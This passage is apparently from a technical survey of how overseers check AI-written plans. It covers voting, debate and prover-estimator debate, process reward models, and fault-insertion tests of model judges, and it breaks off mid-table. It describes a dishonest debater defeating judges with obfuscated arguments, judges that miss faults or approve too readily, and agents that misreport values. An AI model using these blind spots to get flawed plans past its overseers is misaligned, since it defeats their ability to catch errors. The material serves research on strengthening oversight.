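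Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points. With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model scored 79.7%, so the separation erased two-thirds of the gain from chain of thought. Models have changed greatly since then, and the size of these effects may have too. But the trade-off is the same as in the overnight plan, because hiding the rest of the case from a judge removes both distractions and facts that matter. An overseer could use separate contexts for factual questions about a plan, where a persuasive description might bias the answer, and let one judge see everything when deciding whether the plan is coherent.

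### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took the idea of small tasks to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

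Even a model that makes only one mistake in a thousand moves will almost certainly fail. So they gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and had several calls vote on it. The voting continued until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability $p > 0.5$, errors are independent and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, then the probability of getting all $s$ moves right is

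$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}.$$

If each call is right 99% of the time, this gives about a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle without error with a lead of three votes, and about 99% with a lead of four. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so very long tasks remain feasible. The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, because these often came from a call whose reasoning had gone wrong. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough that a lead of three sufficed, and the system solved the puzzle without error.

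Meyerson and colleagues broke the task down themselves. They made each step one move and put the strategy in every prompt: if the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Each call only had to apply this rule to the current position and write down the result. The researchers distinguish insight, which means coming up with a strategy, from execution, and say they set out to test execution.

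The experiment is therefore good evidence that models can reliably answer an enormous number of small questions once someone has found the right ones, but not that models can find those questions themselves. An overseer can use voting to make a long checklist dependable, but not to add items that the checklist lacks.

Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one. Most errors in the puzzle were independent, but one move needed 18 votes because some of the calls read a stack upside down and mistook its bottom disk for the top one. If most copies of a model wrongly answer that a plan needs no backup, more votes will only make that answer look more certain. Planning questions also often have several good answers, which would split a vote that counts only exact matches.

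A worker who sees only the current position also can't tell that an earlier move was a mistake. *LEAD* (2026) tests the same one-move-at-a-time method on the Tower of Hanoi and another puzzle. Discarding the history stops old errors from confusing later steps, but the worker may be unable to recover from an error that gets through, which is the "no-recovery bottleneck" in the paper's subtitle.

In a small additional test, Meyerson and colleagues did let the models choose how to break down a task, in this case multiplying large numbers. Some model calls proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to judging plans, which has no standard breakdown like the one schools teach for multiplication.

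### Is finding the division the hard part?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people are bad at dividing up thinking tasks, so methods that depend on this will fail. He described the argument as a deliberately uncharitable statement of intuitions, harsher than a considered view would be, but it is still the best-known objection to factored cognition.

Wentworth's argument rests mostly on examples from ordinary work. Suppose a business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows how to write one. If they could divide the work cleanly, their contract would be as good as one written by an owner who is also a lawyer. Wentworth expects the owner-lawyer's contract to be much better, even though people have had centuries and plenty of money to spend on learning to divide such work. An engineer in the discussion gave a similar example. A problem with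 a laser may be easiest to solve by changing the software, but only someone who understands both will notice.

Wentworth accepts that some problems divide well, as production lines show. But a general method for supervising AI would have to divide nearly every problem, and one subproblem that doesn't divide well could spoil the result. The relay seemed to confirm this. According to one participant, the notes were mostly useless, and a chain tended to succeed when somebody ignored them and solved the whole problem in a single turn.

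Other researchers made several replies:

- Large companies achieve things that no individual could, and they do it partly by dividing the work. Wentworth answers that the real test is whether a group can succeed when nobody does a large part of the thinking.
- Ten minutes is very short. One researcher had predicted that the relay would fail on its harder problems for this reason, and was more hopeful about turns of half an hour.
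- Copies of one AI model differ from office workers. They have less reason to compete with each other, and developers can work out a good procedure once and give it to every copy. Wentworth agreed with the point about procedures, and said that someone should test it on people first.
- A tree of AI workers could be vastly larger than any company. Wentworth doubts that this would help, since organisations tend to get worse as they grow.

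An overseer of plans can accept much of the objection and still find factored evaluation useful. It doesn't have to work on every plan, because when a judgement can't be divided, the overseer can read the plan as a whole, ask for a simpler one or refuse it. The plan's author has also done some of the dividing already. It is still hard to find the question that connects two parts of the plan, like the one about the 14 days. It therefore seems wise to have at least one judge read the whole plan, if it is short enough, and focus on what the small questions leave out.

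### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An overseer could also let an opponent of the plan choose which questions to ask. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and a human judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. In some later, recursive versions, one side divides its case into subclaims, the debate moves to one of them, and this repeats until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to check. The hope was that an honest debater would lead the judge to the flaw in a bad case, so nobody would need to read all of it.

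Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested this with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions, and fixed a series of problems. For instance, a dishonest debater could state subclaims that were all true but didn't support the conclusion, so the researchers added a separate question about whether the subclaims support it. They found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that both debaters know to be wrong, although neither can say where the mistake is.

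Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Quick tests prove that it has factors without finding them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has none, and argues that there is no factor below some number $X$ and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number, which nobody had managed when they wrote. The dishonest debater can keep halving each range. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, and at most two of them are false.

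In that example, a judge might notice that the argument is suspicious. With plans, it can be harder to tell a sound argument from a flawed one. Suppose an AI system proposes a new railway timetable and argues that it will work because each of its 1,000 connections leaves enough time. A controller with thirty years' experience is sure that the trains will jam by nine in the morning, but can't name the connection that will cause it. If one connection is bad, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. So whether or not the timetable works, the judge will almost always see 20 good connections and an expert who can't explain the objection.

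Honest arguments can be as long as dishonest ones, so the judge can't settle the matter by distrusting long arguments. An expert may know something from experience, and an explanation that a layperson can check step by step may be far longer than the expert's own reasoning. The judge also can't automatically side with the objector, because a dishonest objector could raise the same objection to a sound timetable.

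Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust two kinds of argument: those short enough to check in full, and robust ones, which fail only if many steps are wrong. If it took 100 bad connections to jam the timetable, 20 random checks would find at least one of them about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano think that many important decisions have no justification of either kind.

### Prover-estimator debate

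*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules of recursive debate so that a debater who objects to an argument no longer has to find the flaw in it. In earlier versions, according to the abstract published by the UK's AI Security Institute, a dishonest debater could do a little work and leave the honest one with an impossible amount.

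1. One AI system, the prover, makes a claim and divides it into subclaims.
2. Another, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process for that subclaim, until they reach a claim small enough for a human to judge.

In simplified form, the prover's reward for challenging an estimate is

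$$a\,(z - \hat p),$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimate, $z$ is 1 if the subclaim turns out to be true and 0 if it is false, and $a$ is $+1$ if the prover said "too low" and $-1$ if it said "too high". The prover gains on average only if it can identify estimates that are wrong in a particular direction.

Suppose the estimator, like the controller, expects about three of the 1,000 connections to fail but doesn't know which. It gives each connection a 99.7% probability of working. If failures are independent, the chance that every connection works is about 5%, so the estimator can reject the timetable without identifying a faulty connection. The prover might challenge this by picking a connection at random and claiming that 99.7% is too low. If the estimator is right about the overall rate, the prover gains 0.003 in 99.7% of cases and loses 0.997 in the other 0.3%, for an average gain of zero.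 The prover could do better only if it knew which connections were sound, and we have assumed it doesn't.

The estimates can therefore be wrong for individual subclaims, as long as a prover with limited computing power can't find a pattern in the errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator can keep the prover's average gain in each round below a small limit, and that such an estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's. This stops a dishonest prover from winning just by making its argument too complicated to search.

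An honest prover needs a further condition, called stability, which requires that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims make little difference to the conclusion. The timetable fails this condition because, even if all 1,000 connections are sound, lowering each probability from 100% to 99.7% cuts the chance of success to 5%. The prover can gain only 0.003 by proving that one of them is sound. The estimator would reject this timetable too. If the timetable had enough slack to survive 20 missed connections, its success would be almost certain under the same estimates.

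So some obfuscated arguments remain uncheckable under the protocol, but the overseer's mistakes shift from accepting bad plans with complicated justifications to rejecting good plans with fragile justifications. That is usually an improvement when a step is irreversible. The protocol also gives planners a reason to build in slack and backups, which make a plan both safer and easier to defend. But some true claims may have no stable argument, or none that the prover can find.

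The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. Its bounds are averages over many questions, so they allow rare disastrous errors. It also relies on the human judgements at the end of the debate, so if the people who judge the small claims share a misconception, the estimator will learn to predict their mistakes. And because the prover still chooses the subclaims, someone has to judge whether they support the conclusion. In the overnight plan, this task fell to the judge, who saw three reassuring answers and never learned about the 14 days.

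## Training a model to score planning steps

An overseer with thousands of plans to judge can't hold a debate about each one. A reward model can score every step cheaply, but it learns to reproduce its training labels, so its scores measure whatever the labels measured. Step labels come from four main sources:

| Source | What a high label means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | A person thinks the step is correct and useful | Expensive, and people disagree |
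| A model judge | A language model thinks the step meets written criteria | The judge's blind spots end up in the labels |
| Rollouts | A particular executor often succeeds from this point | Mixes the quality of the plan with the strength of the executor |
| A symbolic planner | In a formal model, the step is possible and leads towards the goal | Someone has to write the model, and it may leave things out |

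### Labels from people and model judges

Lightman and colleagues told their labellers to mark a step neutral if it was appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. The labellers could see the final answer, which helps in mathematics but has no equivalent for a plan that nobody has carried out. The test of progress also needs care with plans. A labeller who applied it literally would mark backing up a database before a migration as neutral, because the backup doesn't move any records to the new server.

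In *VersaPRM* (2025), a model judge applies similar criteria. A good step must be correct, verifiable, appropriate after the earlier steps and a reasonable direction to try, even if that direction turns out to be wrong. This last criterion suits plans, since the overseer can't yet know how a plan will turn out. A correct but redundant step gets the middle label, "OK". But the judge must mark a step bad if checking it would take extensive effort, so a step that only an expert can check gets the same label as a mistake.

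### Labels from rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced these opinions with a measurement. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they had a language model, the completer, finish the solution $N$ times from that step. The soft label is the share of these rollouts that succeed:

$$\hat c_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*],$$

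where $a_j$ is the answer from rollout $j$ and $a^*$ is the known correct answer. The hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise. For a plan, the completer is an executor, and a check of the finished work takes the place of the known answer.

Suppose an executor follows the overnight plan exactly and succeeds at each of its five steps with probability 0.8. It finishes the move $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ of the time. The no-backup plan has four steps, so the same executor finishes it $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$ of the time. If one finished move in fifty garbles the names and the final check detects the error, the no-backup plan still succeeds 40% of the time. The rollout score therefore ranks the flawed plan above the sound one, because skipping the backup leaves one fewer step that can fail.

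If the executor succeeds at each step with probability $p$, the overnight plan scores higher only when $p^5 > 0.98\,p^4$, which means $p > 0.98$. So the ranking reverses if the company finds a good enough executor, even though the plans are the same. The score also counts all failures equally. The company can retry a stalled copy the next night, but it can't recover the lost names.

Running more rollouts makes the ranking more consistent but no more correct. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the variance of the soft label as $r(1-r)/N$, where $r$ is the true success rate and $N$ is the number of rollouts. With eight rollouts, the number Wang and colleagues used, the overnight plan's score has a standard error of about 17 percentage points, so chance largely determines which plan scores higher. With a thousand rollouts each, the no-backup plan scores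 higher almost every time.

The scores of individual steps are misleading too. The backup scores 41% because four later steps of the overnight plan could still fail, while wiping the old server scores 100% because it is the last step. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) call a model that predicts future success a value model, and distinguish it from a PRM, which should judge whether the current step is correct. They warn against multiplying rollout scores the way Lightman and colleagues multiplied probabilities of correctness, because each rollout score already includes the risk of every later step. For the overnight plan, the product would be 11%, a third of its real success rate.

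Hard labels are less sensitive to a weak executor. After the backup, there is a 98.5% chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds, so a sound step rarely gets a 0. Zhang and colleagues found that performance fell as they raised the threshold. But the steps of the no-backup plan get 1s just as easily.

Rollouts are a reasonable choice if the overseer wants to know whether a particular executor can finish a particular plan. AOP's reward model tries to predict this solvability without running the whole plan. Rollouts also need somewhere safe to run, because eight attempts from each step of the overnight plan would take 40 database moves.

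### How often rollout labels are wrong

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, describe two kinds of error in rollout labels. A bad step gets a high label if the completer later corrects it, and a good step gets a low label if the completer then makes a mistake. A reward model they trained on rollout labels gave 89 out of 100 to a step that treated 481 as prime (it is 13 × 37), and 40 to a correct conversion of a number from base 3.

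They also compared hard labels from seven models with human labels for the same steps. The labels agreed only 61 to 67% of the time, and general models with 14 and 32 billion parameters did no better than a maths model with 1.5 billion. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why a stronger completer isn't always better. A completer tends to place the first error too early on questions it rarely solves, because it fails even from a sound start. A capable completer often places the first error too late, because it can fix mistakes.

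There are several ways to clean up the labels:

- Ding and colleagues divide a step's score $c_t$ by the completer's overall success rate on the question, $SC$, and cap the result at 1, giving $\min(c_t/SC,\,1)$. They do this for the steps just before the first apparent error. It compensates for a weak completer, but dividing the scores of two plans by the same number can't reverse their order. The no-backup plan would still tie with the overnight plan or beat it.
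- *Athena* (2025) keeps only the labels on which a weak and a strong completer agree. This removes many labels that depend on the executor's strength, though both completers may succeed with a flawed plan that usually works.
- Xie and colleagues have a model judge read each successful rollout. If a later step corrects the step under test, the rollout no longer counts in that step's favour. An overseer of plans would want something similar, since a capable agent may notice that a backup is missing and make one, and the plan shouldn't get the credit.
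- Zhang and colleagues keep a solution only if the rollouts and a model judge put the first error in the same place. About 40% of their data survived.

Xie and colleagues raised their reward model's average F1 score on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3 by filtering out the corrected rollouts. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first error in a maths solution or confirm that there isn't one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on sound ones, so a model that passes everything scores 0. They then retrained the reward model repeatedly, replacing any label that was far from the model's own prediction, which raised the score to 57.4. This retraining relies on most of the labels being right to begin with.

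Zhang and colleagues compared the three sources of labels by training similar reward models on each. On ProcessBench, the model trained on human labels scored 56.5, the one trained on a judge's labels 46.5 and the one trained on rollouts 40.1, even though the human set was less than a third the size of the others. When the models had to pick the best of eight answers, the order reversed, with the rollout model at 65.9% and the human-label model at 64.9%. This second test gives full credit for a correct answer with flawed reasoning, so it hides a model's failure to catch such reasoning, which is the weakness that should most worry someone overseeing plans.

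The judge in that comparison was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024. When Zhang and colleagues tested general models on ProcessBench, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, far above any of the reward models. Labels from a current judge would probably be much better than those behind the 46.5 score, at least in mathematics.

### Steps after the first error

In their second phase, Lightman and colleagues ended each labelling task at the first negative step. Zhang and colleagues deleted all steps after an error before training. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also uses only the position of the first error, because the meaning of "correct" may be ambiguous after that point.

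An example in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* shows why a step can be hard to label. The problem asks for the smallest possible sum of distinct positive integers whose product is 84. The solution's third step chooses 7, 2, 2 and 3, which breaks the rule that the numbers must be distinct. The fourth step adds them up and gets 14. An annotator could defend marking the fourth step correct, because the addition is right and 14 is the right answer (3, 4 and 7 have the same product and sum), or incorrect, because it adds up the wrong numbers.

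Labelling whole prefixes avoids the choice. A prefix is the problem together with the first $t$ steps, and its label $y_t$ is 1 if it contains any error and 0 if not. A longer prefix contains every error of a shorter one, so

$$y_{t+1} \ge y_t.$$

The labels for the four steps above are 0, 0, 1, 1, and the change from 0 to 1 marks the first error. Nobody has to decide whether the addition was correct. The paper's reward model gave these prefixes error probabilities of 0.18, 0.03, 0.84 and 0.94.

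Prefix labels also make it possible to train on final answers alone. If a solution is wrong exactly when it contains an error, its label is the largest of its prefix labels. Training a model to match that maximum didn't work, because the model learned to flag only the last prefix, which is enough to predict the outcome. The paper's method instead combines the predicted error probabilities $p_t$ in a weighted average:

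$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

Suspicious prefixes get more weight, but every prefix gets some, so the model has to learn about all of them. The setting $\alpha$ controls how much the weight concentrates on the most suspicious ones. Using the solutions from *Math-Shepherd* without rollouts, this method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, while the same base model trained on the rollout labels scored 27.8.

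The method assumes that a correct answer means correct steps, which is false for the solution that reached 14. It can tolerate some cases like this, since the score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0 when the researchers replaced 20% of the correct solutions in a training set with flawed ones still labelled correct. The problem is much worse for the no-backup plan, which would get the wrong label in forty-nine out of fifty finished moves.

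If an overseer assigns the labels directly, prefixes have an advantage for plans because their labels can locate an omission. None of the four lines in the no-backup plan is wrong. Someone could still add a backup after the agent has stopped the website, copied the records and counted them, but it is too late once the agent wipes the old server. The prefix label therefore changes at that last step.

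The disadvantage is that one early mistake marks the rest of the plan as wrong, including steps that need no repair. *BioPRM* (2026) instead labels the steps of laboratory protocols individually, so an early error doesn't automatically make the later steps wrong, and several steps can be wrong at once. Each wrong step also gets an error type: action, object, parameter or state. An overseer could use the prefix label to decide whether to stop the plan and the step labels to list what to fix.

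Plans also change as people revise them. For solutions that contain corrections, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* proposes removing whatever the author has retracted and scoring the rest. If the error probability falls, the revision was an improvement. This is only a proposal so far, and it suits a draft plan better than one in progress, because an agent can't undo some actions, such as wiping a server.

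### Labels from a planner

A formal checker can label steps without rollouts or anyone's opinion if the steps are written in a language it can read. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels steps of natural-language proofs by translating them into Lean. One step was mathematically sound, but its translation named a library theorem in a form that the installed version didn't accept, so *LeanPRM* labeled the step "incorrect".

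Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, avoid this problem by working in the other direction. They start with planning problems in PDDL, where the effect of every action is known exactly, and turn the actions into English. Their data set, PDDL2PRM, comes from this procedure:

1. Begin in the problem's initial state.
2. Pick several random actions, including some that are impossible in that state.
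3. Give each action a reward, translate it into an English sentence with a template, and store it as a possible next step.
4. Use a planner to find an optimal plan from the current state, and take its first action.
5. Repeat from the new state until the goal is reached.

The planner, Fast Downward, uses a search method that guarantees an optimal plan. The procedure moves forward only by optimal actions, so it never has to label a candidate step that follows an error.

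The rewards have five levels. For example, suppose a ferry with room for only one car is at port A with a car on board, and the goal is to unload that car at port B. There is also a port C.

| Category | Reward | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable | 0 | The action's preconditions don't hold | Load a second car |
| Dead end | 0.25 | The goal can't be reached afterwards | None here |
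| Backtracking | 0.5 | The best plan from the new state has to return to an earlier state | Unload the car at A |
| Suboptimal | 0.75 | The action is valid but belongs to no optimal plan | Sail to C |
| Optimal | 1 | The action belongs to at least one optimal plan | Sail to B |

Dead ends occur in domains such as Rooms, where an agent must turn off all the lights in a building and each door breaks after the agent walks through it. If the agent leaves a lit room through its last working door, it can no longer reach the goal.

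The dataset contains 14,714 problems and 984,974 labelled steps from 11 domains, including block stacking, deliveries, lifts, sliding puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi. The optimal plans average about eight actions. Generating the data takes only ordinary processors, whereas rollouts need a language model to write many continuations of every step.

### What planner labels improved

Pisano and Navigli trained reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on existing maths labels, with and without an equal amount of PDDL2PRM data. They also took the strongest published PRM of that size, which Zhang and colleagues had built from filtered rollout labels, and trained it further on planner labels. They left Rooms out of the training data to test the models on an unfamiliar domain. The table gives F1 scores for finding the first error, without and then with planner labels. The column for other subjects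 averages scores on biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic questions from the MR-Ben benchmark.

| Original training | Planning test | Rooms | Maths (ProcessBench) | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest published PRM | 44.0 → 92.1 | 17.3 → 90.3 | 73.5 → 73.6 | 28.2 → 31.8 |
| Human labels, Qwen model | 54.6 → 90.8 | 25.7 → 80.7 | 60.6 → 62.9 | 27.6 → 33.5 |
| Human labels, Llama model | 50.2 → 94.5 | 63.7 → 79.1 | 46.9 → 49.3 | 25.9 → 35.7 |
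| *Math-Shepherd* rollout labels | 2.9 → 89.3 | 0.0 → 89.6 | 30.4 → 44.0 | 4.6 → 18.4 |

Skill at checking mathematics evidently didn't carry over to planning. In Rooms, the strongest published PRM accepted every sound sequence but located only 9.5% of the errors. Both of the original models trained on human labels beat it on both planning tests. After training on planner labels, all four models improved greatly, including in the domain left out of their training.

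The effect on ordinary reasoning was smaller and less consistent. The model trained on rollout labels gained most, perhaps because its original labels were the worst, while the strongest model's maths score hardly changed. Some of the gain may come from having more data, because the combined training sets were twice as large and no comparison model received the same amount of extra data from another source.

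The models also became more likely to report errors, including in sound answers. On medical questions, the Llama model located 24.9% of the errors, up from 14.0%, but the share of sound answers it passed fell from 84.4% to 61.9%. Its F1 score rose, but an overseer who has to investigate every reported error might not consider this an improvement.

Pisano and Navigli read 100 cases to find out what had changed. They report that planner labels helped the models notice when a solution set up the problem wrongly, for example by assuming that objects must stay in three fixed groups when other arrangements were allowed. They suggest that practice in checking preconditions encourages this habit. That habit would be useful for checking plans, where a false assumption can spoil a series of otherwise sensible steps, but a reading of 100 cases is only suggestive evidence.

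### Where planner labels fall short

Planner labels have the opposite bias to rollouts. The score no longer depends on a weak executor, because every action in these domains works if its preconditions hold. But since nothing can go wrong in them, precautions only waste time. Unless the domain model required a backup, an optimal planner would leave it out of the database move. The backup would get 0.75 as a suboptimal step, while every step of the plan without it would get 1.

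The order of the lowest rewards is also questionable for an overseer. A step that leads to a dead end gets a higher reward than an attempt at an impossible action, even though the dead end is permanent and the attempt often does no harm. Dead ends are also rare in the data, because most of the domains remain solvable from almost any state. A developer who wanted a reward model to penalize irreversible steps more reliably could lower the reward for dead ends and add more domains like Rooms.

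The templates limit what a model can learn from this data alone. A model trained only on planner labels scored 91.3 on the planning test but 18.4 on ProcessBench, where the same base model trained on human labels scored 60.6. The templates produce accurate but stilted sentences, and Pisano and Navigli recommend mixing them with more natural reasoning.

A more basic limitation is that every problem in PDDL2PRM already has a formal model. An overseer with a formal model can run a validator and get an exact answer, so a reward model is most useful for plans that have no formal model. The planning tests use the same templated sentences as the training data, and the tests in ordinary English contain questions and worked solutions, not plans. Neither set of tests shows whether a model trained this way would notice the missing backup in an engineer's own description of the database move.

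## Testing reward models and model judges on planning faults

A developer can use fault-insertion testing to check whether a judge notices planning faults, such as a missing backup. The developer takes sound plans, puts one known fault into a copy of each, and counts how often the judge flags the faulty copies and the sound originals. Software engineers have tested their bug detectors this way for half a century.

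### Putting faults into sound plans

A small test set for the database move might look like this:

| Starting plan | Change | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight | None | Accept |
| Overnight | Back up the database just after stopping the website, not before | Accept |
| Overnight | Delete the backup | Incomplete |
| Overnight | Replace the record count with a check that the new server is switched on | Unsound |
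| Overnight | Count the records twice in a row | Redundant |
| Overnight | Have the old server wiped by an agent that can't log in to it | Unsolvable |
| Live-copy | None | Accept |

Moving the backup to its new position is a harmless edit, so it exposes a judge that marks down any change. The live-copy plan exposes a judge that scores plans by how closely they match the overnight plan. Someone also has to check that each inserted fault is really a fault. When Lin and colleagues altered valid plans to test their verifier, about a third of the altered plans were apparently still valid.

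If the judge compares two plans instead of grading one, the developer should present each pair in both orders, because some models favour whichever plan comes first. A judge that always picks the first plan then scores exactly 50%. The developer should also count how often the verdict changes with the order, because a judge that picks the same plan in both orders could also score 50% if it is wrong on half the pairs.

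It's also best to keep the same judge throughout a comparison. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* uses one judge model for all the agents it compares, so that no agent's model grades its own work. It also doesn't pool scores from different judges.

### Catching every fault by flagging everything

The share of faults that a judge catches means little without its rate of false alarms. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk where a script handles refund requests correctly, then inserted faults of six types into copies of its runs. A model with 8 billion parameters flagged 99% of the 300 faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 sound ones. Mohammadi therefore measures paired discrimination,

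$$\Delta = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty copy}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{sound original}),$$

which was about zero for this judge.

A larger model that saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply couldn't detect faults in four categories that don't affect the reply, such as paying a refund without first checking that the customer is eligible. It received exactly the same text for the faulty run as for the sound one, yet it flagged 34 to 76% of the faults in these categories. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 sound runs.

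A judge that flags none of 100 sound runs could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if one run in twenty is faulty, nearly half of the judge's flags would be false. An overseer who plans to investigate every flag needs a test with many sound plans as well as many faulty ones.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used the same method on agents that work with medical records. Six judge models assessed 416 faulty runs, their sound originals and 60 harmless edits. When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the sound runs and couldn't tell them from the faulty ones. When they saw the agent's actions and the record system's responses, they flagged only 7% of the sound runs, and $\Delta$ rose to 0.81 for faults that left the answer unchanged.

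Showing the judges the agent's own reasoning did not improve their performance overall, and it made them less likely to notice when an agent misreported a value. This suggests giving a judge of plans the facts a plan relies on, such as how long the third machine keeps a backup, but being wary of the planner's explanation of why the plan is good.

Inserted faults can be easier to catch than natural ones. When Mohammadi had a language model run the support desk, 13 of its 60 runs failed an automatic check, all because the agent stopped too early. The step-checking judge caught 6 of these 13, but 44 of 50 early stops that Mohammadi had inserted. Both studies tested judges on records of finished runs, which give a judge more information than a plan does.

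### Faulty breakdowns are harder to spot than faulty deductions

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, inserted faults into worked solutions to maths problems. They started with solutions that had passed a check of the answer and of every step. GPT-4o then introduced an error of a specified type, and Gemini 2.5 Pro discarded the attempts that were too obvious or of the wrong type. This left 2,995 flawed solutions, with an average of about nine steps, three of them faulty. The benchmark sorts steps into six reasoning patterns:

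- transformation, which restates the problem
- decomposition, which breaks it into subproblems or plans the steps
- regathering, which collects the facts and principles needed
- deduction, which draws a conclusion from premises
- verification, which checks earlier steps and corrects them
- integration, which combines conclusions into an answer

A faulty decomposition can be unsound, redundant or incomplete. Each of these faults violates one of the four criteria for a good decomposition. The remaining criterion, solvability, is left out because the same model solves every subproblem.

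The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising sound steps and one for recognising faulty ones, and random guessing gets 50. The PRM in the table, which Zhang and colleagues built from filtered rollout labels, had the highest overall score of the six PRMs tested.

| Type of error | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete breakdown | 61.7 | 69.9 | 70.4 |
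| Redundant breakdown | 51.6 | 60.0 | 57.3 |
| Unsound breakdown | 58.4 | 66.1 | 68.0 |
| Deduction (average of six types) | 71.0 | 68.4 | 78.9 |

The PRM was barely better than chance on redundant breakdowns. For an overseer, this is usually the least worrying of the three results.

Incomplete breakdowns were the easiest for the PRM to detect, although judges of clinical notes and film reviews were very bad at noticing omissions. One likely reason for the difference is that the benchmark contains complete solutions. When a breakdown leaves out a subproblem, later steps also go wrong, and a judge gets credit for flagging those steps.

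In one of the paper's examples, the solution to a differential equation contains an unknown constant. The second step plans the rest of the work but omits using a known point to find the constant. A PRM passed this step and found an error only in the fifth, where the missing constant had led to a false conclusion. An overseer with only the plan can't yet see that false conclusion.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and o3-mini both tended to place the first error later than it actually occurred. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s rollout labels instead often flagged sound early steps as errors, as one would expect if the model that produced those labels often failed to reach the correct answer even from sound steps.

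Li, Yu and colleagues suggest that deductions dominate the training data, leaving too few breakdowns for PRMs to learn to recognize bad ones. They think redundant steps are hard to detect because they look normal. They also blame the quality of automatic labels, contrasting *Math-Shepherd* with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which they say was trained on human labels. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was trained on filtered rollout labels, so the contrast doesn't support their point.

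They didn't test these explanations by retraining a model. Pisano and Navigli's results give some support to the first explanation, since planner labels greatly improved the same PRM on planning problems. However, the labels raised its overall score on PRMBench, another test of step errors, only from 65.5 to 67.5.

### Misses and false alarms in nine steps

A single score hides whether a model misses faults or raises false alarms. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was right about 90.8% of the sound steps and 42.9% of the faulty ones. In a plan with nine steps, three of them faulty, it would on average miss $3 \times (1 - 0.429) \approx 1.7$ faults and raise $6 \times (1 - 0.908) \approx 0.6$ false alarms. The same calculation for two other models gives very different results:

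| Model | Faults missed, out of 3 | False alarms, out of 6 sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.2 | 4.6 |

An overseer who relied on the Qwen model would have little to investigate but would miss most of the faults. With the Skywork model, they would have to check nearly the whole plan themselves.

These rates cover all six reasoning patterns. The Qwen model scored below its overall 68.0 on breakdowns, so it would probably do worse on a plan. Since a PRM outputs the probability that a step is correct, the overseer can also raise the threshold below which steps are flagged. This catches more faults but causes more false alarms, and it is usually worthwhile before an irreversible step.

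### A bias towards approval

The general models that Li, Yu and colleagues tested were also more accurate on sound steps than on faulty ones. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar bias when models judged the actions of agents that search the web, read files and serve customers.

The benchmark contains 1,000 runs with 8,509 steps, all labelled by people. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, and −1 if it is incorrect or harmful. It gets 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, as when an agent opens a valid web address and the page fails to load. Steps that depend on an earlier mistake also get −1 until the agent corrects it.

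Two experts labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. They could see labels from three language models, which may have influenced them. When a separate group relabelled 100 runs without seeing those labels, they agreed with the original experts' labels on 84.1% of the steps.

| | Steps labelled correctly | First error located correctly |
|---|---|---|
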